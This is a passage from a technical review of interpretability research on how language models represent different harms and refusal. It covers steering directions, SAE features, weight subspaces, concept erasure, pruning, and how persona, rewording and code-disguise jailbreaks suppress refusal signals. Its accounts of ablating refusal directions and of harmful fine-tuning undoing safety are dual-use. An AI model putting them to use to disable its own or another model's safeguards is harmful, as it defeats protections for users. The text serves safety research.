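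The directions for crimes and hate speech have a cosine of 0.917, which is probably too low to be sampling error. When Joad and colleagues recomputed the direction for crimes from different samples of prompts, the results had an average cosine of 0.990 with one another. The average for hate speech was 0.989, but this is less informative because the dataset has only 50 such prompts, so any two samples of 32 must share at least 14. The two directions also differ more than a cosine of 0.917 may suggest, since the part of one at right angles to the other is √(1 − 0.917²), or about 40%, of its length.

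### Different directions, similar refusals

The directions differ much less in their effect on behaviour. Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds with any of the 11 directions, including the one from incomplete questions.

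However, strong steering hides some differences. At three fifths of that strength, the directions for hate speech and crimes made Gemma refuse every harmless request, but the one for incomplete questions made it refuse only 47%. All the directions probably point partly towards refusal, so a large enough push along any of them has the same result. The hate-speech and crimes directions had nearly the same effect even at a still lower strength, where they made Gemma refuse 65% and 66% of harmless requests, respectively.

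Steering did change how the model refused. Steering along the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma cite its limits as an AI in every refusal. For instance, it declined to help with a theft on the grounds that it could not steal. With the directions for hate speech and crimes, it cited safety or ethics in most refusals. The directions seem to distinguish reasons for refusing, so two harms that a model refuses for the same reason may have similar directions.

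Joad and colleagues checked whether the directions merely reflect topics. Each of the 11 sets covered many subjects, and all included politics and law. The researchers also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. For one direction built from safety prompts, this raised the number of refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites raised the number of refusals of the intended kind slightly, from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two did not raise it. These results suggest that the directions reflect the reason for refusing, though the evidence is uneven.

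The ablation results are harder to interpret. Removing the hate-speech direction from Gemma turned fewer than 1% of its refusals into answers, and removing most of the others had similarly little effect. The test prompts included hate speech, yet removing the hate-speech direction changed only about one refusal in 160 across the safety-related sets, so it evidently had little effect on hate speech either. Joad and colleagues describe such directions as transferring poorly to other categories, but this may not mean that each direction controls only its own category.

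A direction computed from all 11 sets together worked better. In Gemma, it changed 46% of refusals on average across five samples of prompts, and 74% with the best sample. The 81% reported in the main text is listed in the appendix under a more selective choice of prompts. This result is evidence for a shared core, but not for separate parts around it.

### A core and a tail of features

Joad and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 features to look for both parts. For each set of requests, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on requests the model refused than on harmless requests it answered. They then compared the top 1,000 features from each set. They describe a core of features common to all kinds of refusal, plus a tail of features specific to one or a few kinds.

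The core is large by this measure. At layer 20 of Gemma, hate speech and crimes share 951 of their 1,000 features, and hate speech and incomplete questions share 849. Joad and colleagues report that 893 features appear in all 11 lists at this layer, but that cannot be right, because two of the lists share only 767. The overlap may also be inflated, because an SAE uses only a few features at a time. Many of the 1,000 may therefore barely distinguish the two groups of prompts, and could be on every list for reasons unrelated to refusal.

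Few features are unique to an individual harm. Only three of the features for hate speech and seven of those for crimes appear in no other list, compared with 43 for incomplete questions and 87 for one of the two general safety sets. Most features for hate speech are therefore also features for other refusals, although the model could still distinguish hate speech by how strongly they are active or in what combination.

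GPT-4 labelled some of the specialised features, with labels such as harassment for hate speech and help with criminal acts for crimes. But the labels depend on which prompts GPT-4 saw. It labelled one feature as malware and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) when the examples came from the crimes set, and as transcribing attached media when they came from the set of unsupported requests. A label is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents one particular harm.

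### Subtracting general harm

All of these measurements come from the token just before the answer, where a model may already be preparing to refuse. Park and colleagues instead used the last token of the user's instruction, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) had located the representation of harmfulness. They also explicitly removed the part the harms share, so theirs is the closest test so far of whether anything specific to each harm remains.

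They used the same list of harms as Shah and colleagues, but worked with its 11 broad categories instead of its 55 subcategories. For each category they used 100 matched pairs, 20 from each of its five subcategories. A twelfth set of 100 pairs drew on all the categories about equally. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. They repeated the procedure with Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

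At every layer, they computed a direction for each category and a general one from the mixed set, then subtracted the general part to get the residuals.

The matched pairs are an important improvement over a shared pool of harmless prompts because each category has its own baseline, so much of the subject matter and phrasing should cancel out. How much cancels depends on the pair. The file-deleting virus and the backup tool mentioned earlier both involve software that handles files. But the example for adult content pairs a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, and subtracting one from the other leaves sexual content as well as anything the model represents as harmful about it.

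The selected pairs include only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, so the directions may contain some refusal as well as harm, even at the earlier token.

### Which residuals make harmless requests seem harmful

A residual might represent only the topic of a category, such as money or software. To test whether it also represents harm, Park and colleagues asked each model whether a harmless instruction from Alpaca could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". They added a residual to the activations over the instruction's words, at every layer, and counted how many more times the model answered "Certainly". A second sample of 100 instructions gave consistent results.

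The researchers scaled all the residuals in a layer to the same length, a fixed fraction of the length of the general harm vector, so differences between categories can't come from differences in residual length. But the test doesn't show how much a residual contributes in ordinary use, where it may be much shorter than the version they added.

The residuals for adult content and for the combined category of hate, harassment and violence had by far the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm (which includes self-harm), illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller positive effects. Those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and personal financial advice had weak effects or almost none.

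The three models ranked the categories in nearly the same order. The rank correlation was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. With 11 categories, swapping three pairs of neighbours and leaving the other five categories in place gives a correlation of 0.97. Only the order can be compared across models, because Qwen needed steering more than twice as strong to show much effect.

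Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness, while others mainly carry their category's subject matter. This is the best evidence that a model can represent some of a category's harmfulness separately from the shared core. It also suggests that this varies by harm, so a result for hate speech may not hold for malware.

The pattern may have other explanations. If the residual for adult content makes a harmless instruction look like a request about sex, the model may call it harmful because of the subject. Park and colleagues compared results with and without steering in this test, but did not report results for random directions or for directions taken from harmless topics. Steering with a direction for a topic such as romance or medicine would show how often a change of subject alone makes the model answer "Certainly". The agreement between models does not rule this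 explanation out, since they all received prompts built in the same way.

A weak residual is also ambiguous. Fraud, economic harm, malware and much of illegal activity involve helping someone break the law, whereas hate speech and adult content are objectionable mainly as text. Because several categories resemble fraud, the general direction may already contain most of what makes fraud harmful. Removing that direction would then leave little except the topic, even if the model represents fraud as very harmful. One could test this by recomputing the general direction without those categories. If the residual for fraud then had a much larger effect, its original weakness would come more from the list of categories than from the model.

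### Which residuals make a model refuse

Park and colleagues also gave the models harmless instructions, added the residuals, and counted refusals. These results were less consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.80 between Gemma and Llama, 0.75 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.59 between Llama and Qwen. The residual for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

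Within each model, residuals that made instructions seem more harmful also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. But in Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of instructions the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, yet made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised the share by just 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%.

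The gap between 60.6 points and 1.0% is too large to be due to chance. The difference in refusals is less certain, because with about 100 instructions it is one refusal against seven. Park and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for fixed phrases such as "I cannot", which they acknowledge may miss other ways of declining. Still, a model that labels most of the instructions potentially harmful and then carries out nearly all of them is not using one signal for both tasks.

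### How a residual becomes general harm

Adding a residual at one layer usually increases general harm in later layers, even though the residual contains none in its own layer. Park and colleagues found that this effect was usually largest when they added the residual in the middle to later layers. It also grew as they increased the size of the added residual from 20% to 60% of the activation's length.

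General harm can increase in this way because each layer transforms the activations, and angles need not survive the transformation. Suppose steering adds a small change δ at one layer. To a first approximation, the change at a later layer is Jδ, where J is the matrix that describes how small changes at the first layer affect the later one. If g′ is the general harm direction at the later layer, the change along it is

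g′·(Jδ) = (Jᵀg′)·δ

This is zero only if δ is at right angles to Jᵀg′, the direction at the earlier layer that the network will turn into general harm. The residuals are at right angles to g, the direction of general harm at the earlier layer, and g may be quite different from Jᵀg′.

For example, suppose a model has three coordinates, which represent general harm, hate speech and the topic of the prompt, in that order. The next layer adds half of the hate-speech coordinate to the general-harm coordinate. A harmless prompt at (0, 0, 2) stays where it is. Steering by 2 along the hate-speech coordinate moves it to (0, 2, 2), which is still at right angles to general harm. The next layer then moves it to (1, 2, 2), which raises its cosine with general harm from 0 to 1/3.

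A real model might work this way if it first detects particular harms and then combines them into a general signal. That would fit the layer-by-layer study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described earlier, in which harmful prompts lined up with the general harm direction only gradually. The model would then compute the shared core partly from the separate parts.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The comparison with five random directions suggests that the increase did not come simply from disturbing the model. But a random direction probably does not correspond to anything the model uses, and directions for harmless topics would again be a stricter comparison. Pushes of up to 60% of an activation's length are also much larger than the small changes the approximation assumes.

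The residuals are not independent of general harm. Adding the hate-speech residual can make later layers treat a harmless prompt as harmful in general, which may affect how the model handles anything else. Park and colleagues added residuals but did not remove them, so their results do not show whether a model needs its hate-speech residual to recognise or refuse hate speech.

### Removing one kind of refusal

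*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) comes closest to providing evidence from removal. It compared two kinds of request that Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses: harmful ones, such as requests for help making weapons, and questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.252.

They then ablated 250 SAE features associated with each kind at layer 20. Without ablation, the model refused every request of both kinds.

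| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Those for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

One would want the same selectivity for individual harms. But the effect on behaviour was smaller than the refusal rates suggest, because when the model stopped formally refusing questions about itself, it mostly avoided answering them in some other way. The selectivity also depended on the layer. At layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests also made the model more compliant with questions about itself.

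The experiment was very small, using ten prompts to find each direction and 10 to 20 for testing. More importantly, it compared harm with something that is not a harm. In the same model, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.917, so there is much less reason to expect such selectivity between two harms. Pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues also give reason to doubt it, because removing weights for one harm weakened the others.

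A model might still learn to represent different kinds of refusal separately. Khindkar and Povarova describe work by Alagharu and colleagues (2026), who trained a model with special tokens for different categories of refusal. The training produced separable directions for the categories, which they used to control several kinds of refusal. An ordinary model, trained without these tokens, may have no comparable separation.

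## The view that harm cannot be separated from ordinary ability

On this view, harmful behaviour is entangled with ordinary competence, so no edit can remove it without also removing useful ability, even if the model represents different harms separately. Support for the view comes partly from experiments on how training changes weights, and partly from a theorem about erasing concepts from activations.

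### Building a candidate safety subspace

Safety training changes a model's weights, and several defences against harmful fine-tuning rely on the idea that safety can be found in the directions in which the weights change most. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this idea in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025, revised 2026), using Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

For each weight matrix, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from those of the developer's released aligned model to get the alignment update. They used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of this update by how much of the change each accounts for. If the first k directions are the columns of a matrix U, the projection P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of another update that lies in those directions. The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model on new data to get a new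 update T. They split T into PT and T − PT and added only one of the two parts to the model.

The alignment update also contains everything else developers teach at that stage, such as following instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore built a second subspace by fine-tuning the base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of risky questions with labelled answers. But this training did not make the models very safe. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 2 7B's score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own aligned version scores 1.74. Failing to find safety in this second subspace is therefore weak evidence.

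### Harmfulness and usefulness rise together

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate the answers to a standard set of harmful requests. If the subspace were specific to safety, keeping only its directions should preserve much of what the model learned from the harmful answers and little of what it learned from the mathematics problems.

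The table shows the effect of keeping a quarter of the directions, as a share of the full update's effect. The random directions come from the same alignment update.

| Model | Mathematics gain, top directions | Mathematics gain, random directions | Harmfulness increase, top directions | Harmfulness increase, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
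| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The top directions carried more of the harmful learning than random ones did, but they also carried more of the mathematics learning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along these directions have large effects on all kinds of behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, the top directions seem to carry a larger share of the harmful learning than of the mathematics learning, and the two larger Qwen models show a similar tendency. This comparison is rough because the full mathematics gain in these three models was only 7 to 11 percentage points and the paper rounds accuracy to the nearest point.

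The second experiment is closer to what a company might face when a customer's training data contains some harmful material. The researchers mixed 20% harmful answers into the mathematics data and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting update. They describe this as removing the safety directions, but the published scores rise with the listed fraction, so the tables appear to give the share kept. For Llama 2 7B, they show:

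| Share of directions kept | Mathematics accuracy, top directions | Harmfulness, top directions | Mathematics accuracy, random directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 0.20 | 1.74 | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 0.23 | 1.91 | 0.23 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.15 | 0.26 | 2.09 |
| 75% | 0.27 | 2.38 | 0.28 | 2.38 |
| 99% | 0.28 | 2.74 | 0.28 | 2.79 |
| All (full update) | 0.30 | 3.08 | 0.30 | 3.08 |

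Harmfulness and usefulness rise and fall together, but not in strict proportion, although the paper describes the relationship as proportional. Keeping half of the directions preserves half of the mathematics gain but less than a third of the increase in harmfulness. Random directions work just as well, so the advantage comes from shrinking the update, not from the supposed safety subspace.

Several checks support the result. Accuracy on MMLU changed by no more than about a point in the two smaller Qwen models, so the projections were not just damaging the models in general. The pattern also held in a version of Llama 3.2 1B that the researchers had made safer with preference optimisation. When they projected one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model, none of the ten layers they tried separated harm from mathematics.

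### Overlap in weights and activations

These experiments leave open whether some other subspace is specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared whole updates with one another. For each update, they took the smallest set of directions that captures a chosen share of its squared length. If A and B are matrices whose columns are two such sets, with k₁ and k₂ directions, the overlap is

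overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. In a space of 100 dimensions, two ten-dimensional subspaces that share five directions and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for random ones.

The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. One might expect the alignment and harmful updates to do so, since they push a model's safety in opposite directions, but that pair did not overlap most in any layer of any model. The mathematics and harmful updates could overlap simply because both start from the same aligned model and come from similar short training runs. However, the models trained only on safe answers count against that explanation, because their mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update, even though the mathematics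 and harmful updates shared a starting point.

The researchers applied the same measure to activations and found, as mentioned at the start, that harmful prompts can overlap more with useful ones than with each other. They used 5,000 prompts each from competition mathematics, BeaverTails, and ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. The result held when they looked at earlier tokens and when they replaced the mathematics with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal.

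Overlap between activations is weaker evidence of entanglement than the weight experiments, because two sets of activations can vary along the same directions and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmless prompts lie at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and harmful ones at (−10, 1) and (10, 1). The first coordinate accounts for at least 99% of the squared length in both sets, so their dominant directions are identical and the overlap is 1. Yet the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Also, one harmful source consists of questions and the other of statements, and this difference alone could lower their overlap.

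Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along particular directions can strongly affect refusal in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable linear subspace encodes only safety, so that engineers can edit or protect it without affecting what the model learns.

### A theorem about erasing harm

Yang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025) that perfect separation is mathematically impossible. A version of the paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026 as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*.

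Yang and colleagues start from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which showed how to edit activations so that no linear probe can detect a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The edit gives prompts with and without the concept the same average activation. A non-linear classifier may still detect the concept, and Yang and colleagues ask what would have to be given up to prevent that too.

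Let x be a model's activation, z the label harmful or harmless, and r an edit. The theorem assumes that x has finite variance and is statistically related to z. It requires the edited activation r(x) to be independent of z, so that no classifier can recover the label. Damage is the average squared change, J(r) = E‖r(x) − x‖². According to the theorem, the least damaging such edit replaces every activation with the overall average μ, which removes all other information along with the information about harm.

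Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate is 1 if a request involves encrypting files and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the files belong to someone else and 0 otherwise. A request is harmful only if both are 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Linear erasure removes the sum of the two coordinates and keeps their difference. The difference is 0 for harmful requests and averages 0 for harmless ones, so a linear probe can't use it to tell them apart. But a non-linear classifier can, because any request whose difference is 1 or −1 must be harmless. Since all harmful requests lie at one point, a fixed edit of these two coordinates can hide the label only by moving every request to the same point. That also erases whether a request involves encryption and whether the files belong to someone else, both of which the model needs for ordinary work.

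The theorem claims more than this, however, and the proof in the 2025 version has a gap. It expands the damage as

J(r) = E‖r(x) − μ‖² + E‖x − μ‖² − 2E[(r(x) − μ)·(x − μ)]

and sets the last term to zero, reasoning that if r(x) is independent of the label, it must be constant among prompts with the same label. Independence requires only that r(x) have the same distribution for both labels. Add a third coordinate to the example, equal to 1 for English and −1 for French, with both languages equally common among harmful and harmless requests. An edit can replace the first two coordinates with their averages and leave the language alone. The result contains no trace of harm, and the damage is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for replacing everything. The theorem as stated is therefore too strong, since information unrelated to harm can survive.

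*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives a more accurate limit. It assumes a finite number of possible activations, each of which occurs with only one label. Perfect erasure is then possible, and the edited activation can keep at most H(x|z) bits, the uncertainty about the activation x that remains once the label z is known. In the encryption example without the language coordinate, this is about 1.19 of the original 2 bits.

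A randomized edit reaches that limit. It replaces the activation of each harmful request with that of a randomly chosen harmless one. It leaves the activations of harmless requests unchanged, so the model loses no ability on them. No one can tell from the edited activations which requests were harmful. The model handles a harmful request as if it were a different, harmless one, which is acceptable if the aim is safety.

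But such an edit must first recognise every harmful request. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the theory to continuous activations by giving each class its own invertible map onto a common distribution, and it also requires a perfect classifier. When the classes overlap, misclassified examples go through the wrong map and the distributions no longer match exactly. For harm, these mistakes would probably be most common with borderline requests, such as questions about computer security.

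Practical methods therefore have to trade off leftover information about a concept against damage to other concepts. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) reduced this damage on 13 language models by moving activations only in directions in which activations from natural text already vary. With the same limit on damage, its best version removed more of the target concept than the strongest earlier method. How much useful ability a model must lose along with harm then has no general mathematical answer and has to be found by experiment.

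### Retraining a model so that harm is easier to isolate

Yang and colleagues propose changing the model instead of searching for a better edit. Their method, COCA, rewrites the training answers so that the model reasons about a request, lists the concepts involved, and checks whether any are unsafe before it refuses or answers. GPT-4o wrote these additions for a training set of 10,000 illegal and 60,000 helpful instructions. Naming the harm explicitly is meant to make harmful and benign requests easier to separate linearly.

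They tested this with two methods that leave the model's original weights unchanged and train small edits to its activations. ReFT edits the hidden states, and LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate is averaged over six kinds of attack on refusals, and ability is averaged over five tests of mathematics and programming.

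| Method | Attack success | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT, ordinary answers | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| ReFT, rewritten answers | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| LoFiT, ordinary answers | 44.9% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT, rewritten answers | 10.4% | 44.3% |
| Affine concept editing | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.8% | 44.1% |

With LoFiT, the rewritten answers cut attack success by about three quarters without reducing overall ability. The drop was somewhat smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, from 40.0% to 16.9%, though wrongful refusals also fell in that model.

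The two methods at the bottom of the table did not use the rewritten answers, and their results support opposite conclusions. Affine concept editing shifts activations along a direction computed from example pairs, without any training. It blocked most attacks but destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics and programming, as would be expected if harm and ability were entangled. Circuit breakers train the model to send the activations for harmful requests somewhere unrelated, much like the random replacement described above. They blocked even more attacks and left ability intact, so in this case harm was separated from ability. However, the model's answers to attacks were often gibberish. On one set of 2,000 harmful prompts, 39% of the outputs were malformed.

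It is less clear that COCA works by concentrating harm in one place. Yang and colleagues support this claim with a proof that, after training, the covariance between the activations and the harm label lies along a single direction. But the covariance with a yes-or-no label is a single vector in any model, and it does not capture non-linear relationships. A plot of layer 16 is better evidence, since it shows harmful and helpful requests separating more clearly after the retraining. The researchers measured success using attacks and did not test whether a non-linear probe could still detect harm in the edited activations.

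In one comparison, they replaced the specific concepts in the training answers with a general one, such as "violation of ethical guidelines", and every kind of attack succeeded more often, in the worst case by more than 30 percentage points. Naming the particular harm seems to help, although the general label also gives the model less practice in analysing requests, which may explain part of the difference.

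### Why individual weights can separate what subspaces cannot

The pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues contradict the strong form of this view, because they removed much of the harmful output of aligned models with limited loss of ability. Another version of their paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, adds tests of mathematics and programming. The models also kept most of their ability on these tests, and the largest loss was in following instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues also judged usefulness by mathematics, so the choice of subject is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But the pruning experiments test whether a model keeps the mathematics it already knows, whereas the projection experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues test how much new mathematics it retains from fine-tuning.

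Both findings can be correct, because pruning can remove a single weight, whereas the projections that Ponkshe and colleagues used act on whole output directions. The weight in row i and column j of a matrix controls how output i depends on input j, and pruning sets it to zero without changing any other weight. To cancel a change to that weight, a projection would also have to cancel the changes to every other weight in row i. Suppose harmful answers depend on 200 weights, each in a different row of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Removing those rows would affect 819,200 weights, most of which presumably serve ordinary tasks.

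The two methods also choose their targets differently. Singular value decomposition picks out the directions in which the weights changed most, whatever the effect on behaviour. If those 200 weights changed by a typical amount, they would contribute about 0.001% of the update's squared length and have almost no influence on the top directions. Attribution, the method behind the pruning, selects weights by their estimated effect on behaviour.

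The claim that selection matters is well tested. Orgad and colleagues also pruned random weights and the next-ranked weights, and neither had the same effect. Selection may also explain why the subspace search failed, but this is still conjecture because nobody seems to have run both methods on the same model. A direct test would choose subspaces by their effect on harmful answers, exclude directions that matter for benign ones, and see whether removing those subspaces works as well as pruning. If it did, the problem would be how Ponkshe and colleagues chose their subspaces, not the use of subspaces itself.

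Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, both pruning and projection failed to separate harm from ordinary ability. Pruning worked better in larger models, but Ponkshe and colleagues tested none above 7 billion parameters. The OLMo 3 checkpoints showed that the stage of training affects how well pruning works, but this can't explain the negative results from projection, because Ponkshe and colleagues also used aligned models.

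The edits in these experiments also have different aims. Pruning removes an ability the model already has, whereas the projections try to stop new training from making the model harmful. An edit could achieve the first and fail at the second, and a little harmful training did undo much of the pruning. Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result, in which freezing a sparse set of weights important for safety did not keep a model safe during further fine-tuning. Harmful training can apparently work through other routes in the network, which may well be the general-purpose directions found in the projection experiments.

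The two papers also measure harmfulness differently. Ponkshe and colleagues gave their models harmful requests without any attack, so a model could score as harmless just by refusing. Orgad and colleagues bypassed or disabled refusal to see what the model could still write. The first score may therefore mostly reflect willingness to comply and the second ability, which could be represented in different places inside a model.

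## Recognising, refusing and producing harm

The three views conflict partly because researchers measure different things. A model can recognise that a request is harmful, refuse it, or write the harmful answer, and harms may be more separate in one of these than in another. For example, a model might have separate detectors for malware and hate speech that both feed a single refusal mechanism.

In such a model, the measured similarity between harms would depend on which token researchers examined. Suppose that at the end of a request, the harm directions for malware and hate speech are (1, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0), where the first coordinate represents general harm. Their cosine is 1/5, or 0.2. A few tokens later, the model is about to refuse both requests, which adds 5 to the fourth coordinate of each direction. The directions are now (1, 2, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 2, 5), and their cosine is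 26/30, or about 0.87. The model still distinguishes the two harms as it did before, even though their directions are now much more similar.

### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each one they found a direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. A year later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reported that more than one direction can control refusal. It searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing average activations, and found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5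 and Llama 3 models it tested. Any mixture of the directions in a set, with no negative weights, also controlled refusal, though some mixtures worked much less well as the sets grew.

Several perpendicular directions could still belong to one mechanism, which is why the paper uses the stricter test of representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer, and let x₋ᵤ be what it would have been if direction u had been ablated there and in every earlier layer. Two directions u and w are independent if, at every layer tested,

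cos(x₋ᵤ, w) = cos(x, w) and cos(x₋w, u) = cos(x, u)

Perpendicular directions can fail this test for the same reason that category residuals can turn into general harm in later layers. For example, suppose an activation is (2, 1, 10), where u is the first coordinate, w is the second, and the third stands for everything else. Its cosine with w is about 0.10, and stays about 0.10 when ablating u leaves (0, 1, 10). If the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, the original activation becomes (2, 2, 10) and its cosine with w rises to 0.19, while the ablated activation stays at 0.10. Ablating u therefore roughly halves the cosine with w one layer later.

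When the researchers searched only for independent directions, they still found several that affected refusal more than random ones did. Each new direction was usually weaker than those before it, but their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together had a larger effect than ablating the usual difference-of-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, although the researchers optimised every direction towards the same example answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct ones.

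Both papers pooled harmful requests of many kinds, so their results don't show that each harm has its own refusal mechanism. A model could have five independent ways of refusing that all apply equally to fraud and hate speech.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it might represent the harmfulness of the request as well as the decision to decline. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish the two. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At both points, the model has read the entire request.

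Most harmful requests are refused and most harmless ones accepted, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues formed one cluster from refused harmful instructions and another from accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to:

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
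| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the activations group by whether the request is harmful, and a few tokens later they group by whether the model is about to refuse. The harmless requests that a model refuses often look like harmful ones, but at the earlier token they group with the other harmless requests. This suggests that the model is responding to more than alarming words.

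The difference between average activations at the earlier token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. But adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so counting refusals can't show that the two directions do different things. The researchers therefore designed the reply-inversion task, which Park and colleagues later used to test their category residuals. It works as follows:

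1. Take a harmless instruction, such as one about baking a cake, and ask whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the permitted answers. The model normally answers "No".
2. Add the harmfulness direction. The answer tends to change to "Certainly", as if the model now took the instruction to be harmful.
3. Add the refusal direction instead. The answer generally stays "No".
4. Repeat with a harmful instruction, for which the normal answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction.

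The results for harmful instructions suggest that the refusal direction mostly promotes words of refusal, since it produces "No" even when "No" means that the request is safe. This also makes the result for harmless instructions harder to interpret. If the refusal direction made a cake recipe seem harmful to the model but also pushed it towards saying "No", the push could hide the change in judgement. Asking the model instead whether the request is safe, so that "No" means harmful, would help to distinguish the two effects.

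A later replication, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), supports the harmfulness half of the task in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but not in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen and 23% in Llama. But when the Llama test was repeated with a random direction of the same length for comparison, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The experiments by Park and colleagues had no random control, and this result makes that more of a concern, although they used an earlier Llama model.

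Zhao and colleagues also compared categories of harm and found that the harmfulness directions varied more between categories than the refusal directions did. This fits the toy example at the start of the section. It also fits the results of Joad and colleagues, who measured just before the answer and found that hate speech and help with crimes had nearly the same direction. These findings suggest that a model recognises harms in partly different ways but refuses them in much the same way.

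However, the later token also carries information about the type of harm. Howard and colleagues' ten-category probes distinguished the harms well at the last token of the prompt, which supposedly encodes whether the model will refuse. Similar refusal directions therefore do not mean that information about the category has been lost by that point.

### Recognising harm while answering anyway

If recognising harm and refusing requests are separate, an attack could defeat one and leave the other intact. Zhao and colleagues found that some successful attacks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. They built a detector from this representation, and in Qwen2 it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion. Llama Guard 3,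 a model trained to detect harmful requests, managed 17.8%.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a more varied pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks that gave the model a persona suppressed its internal representation of refusal but not of harmfulness. Attacks that reworded the request suppressed harmfulness but not refusal, and attacks that disguised it as code suppressed both. The models complied with reworded requests even though their activations at the end of the prompt pointed towards refusal, so a strong reading along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

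Chua and colleagues also computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. In the persona and rewording attacks, the harmfulness signal was strong during the answer, even where it had been weak at the end of the prompt. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. But they computed the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with benign answers to different prompts, so it may partly reflect the subject of the text. A model writing about weapons will have activations related to weapons whether or not it represents the text as harmful.

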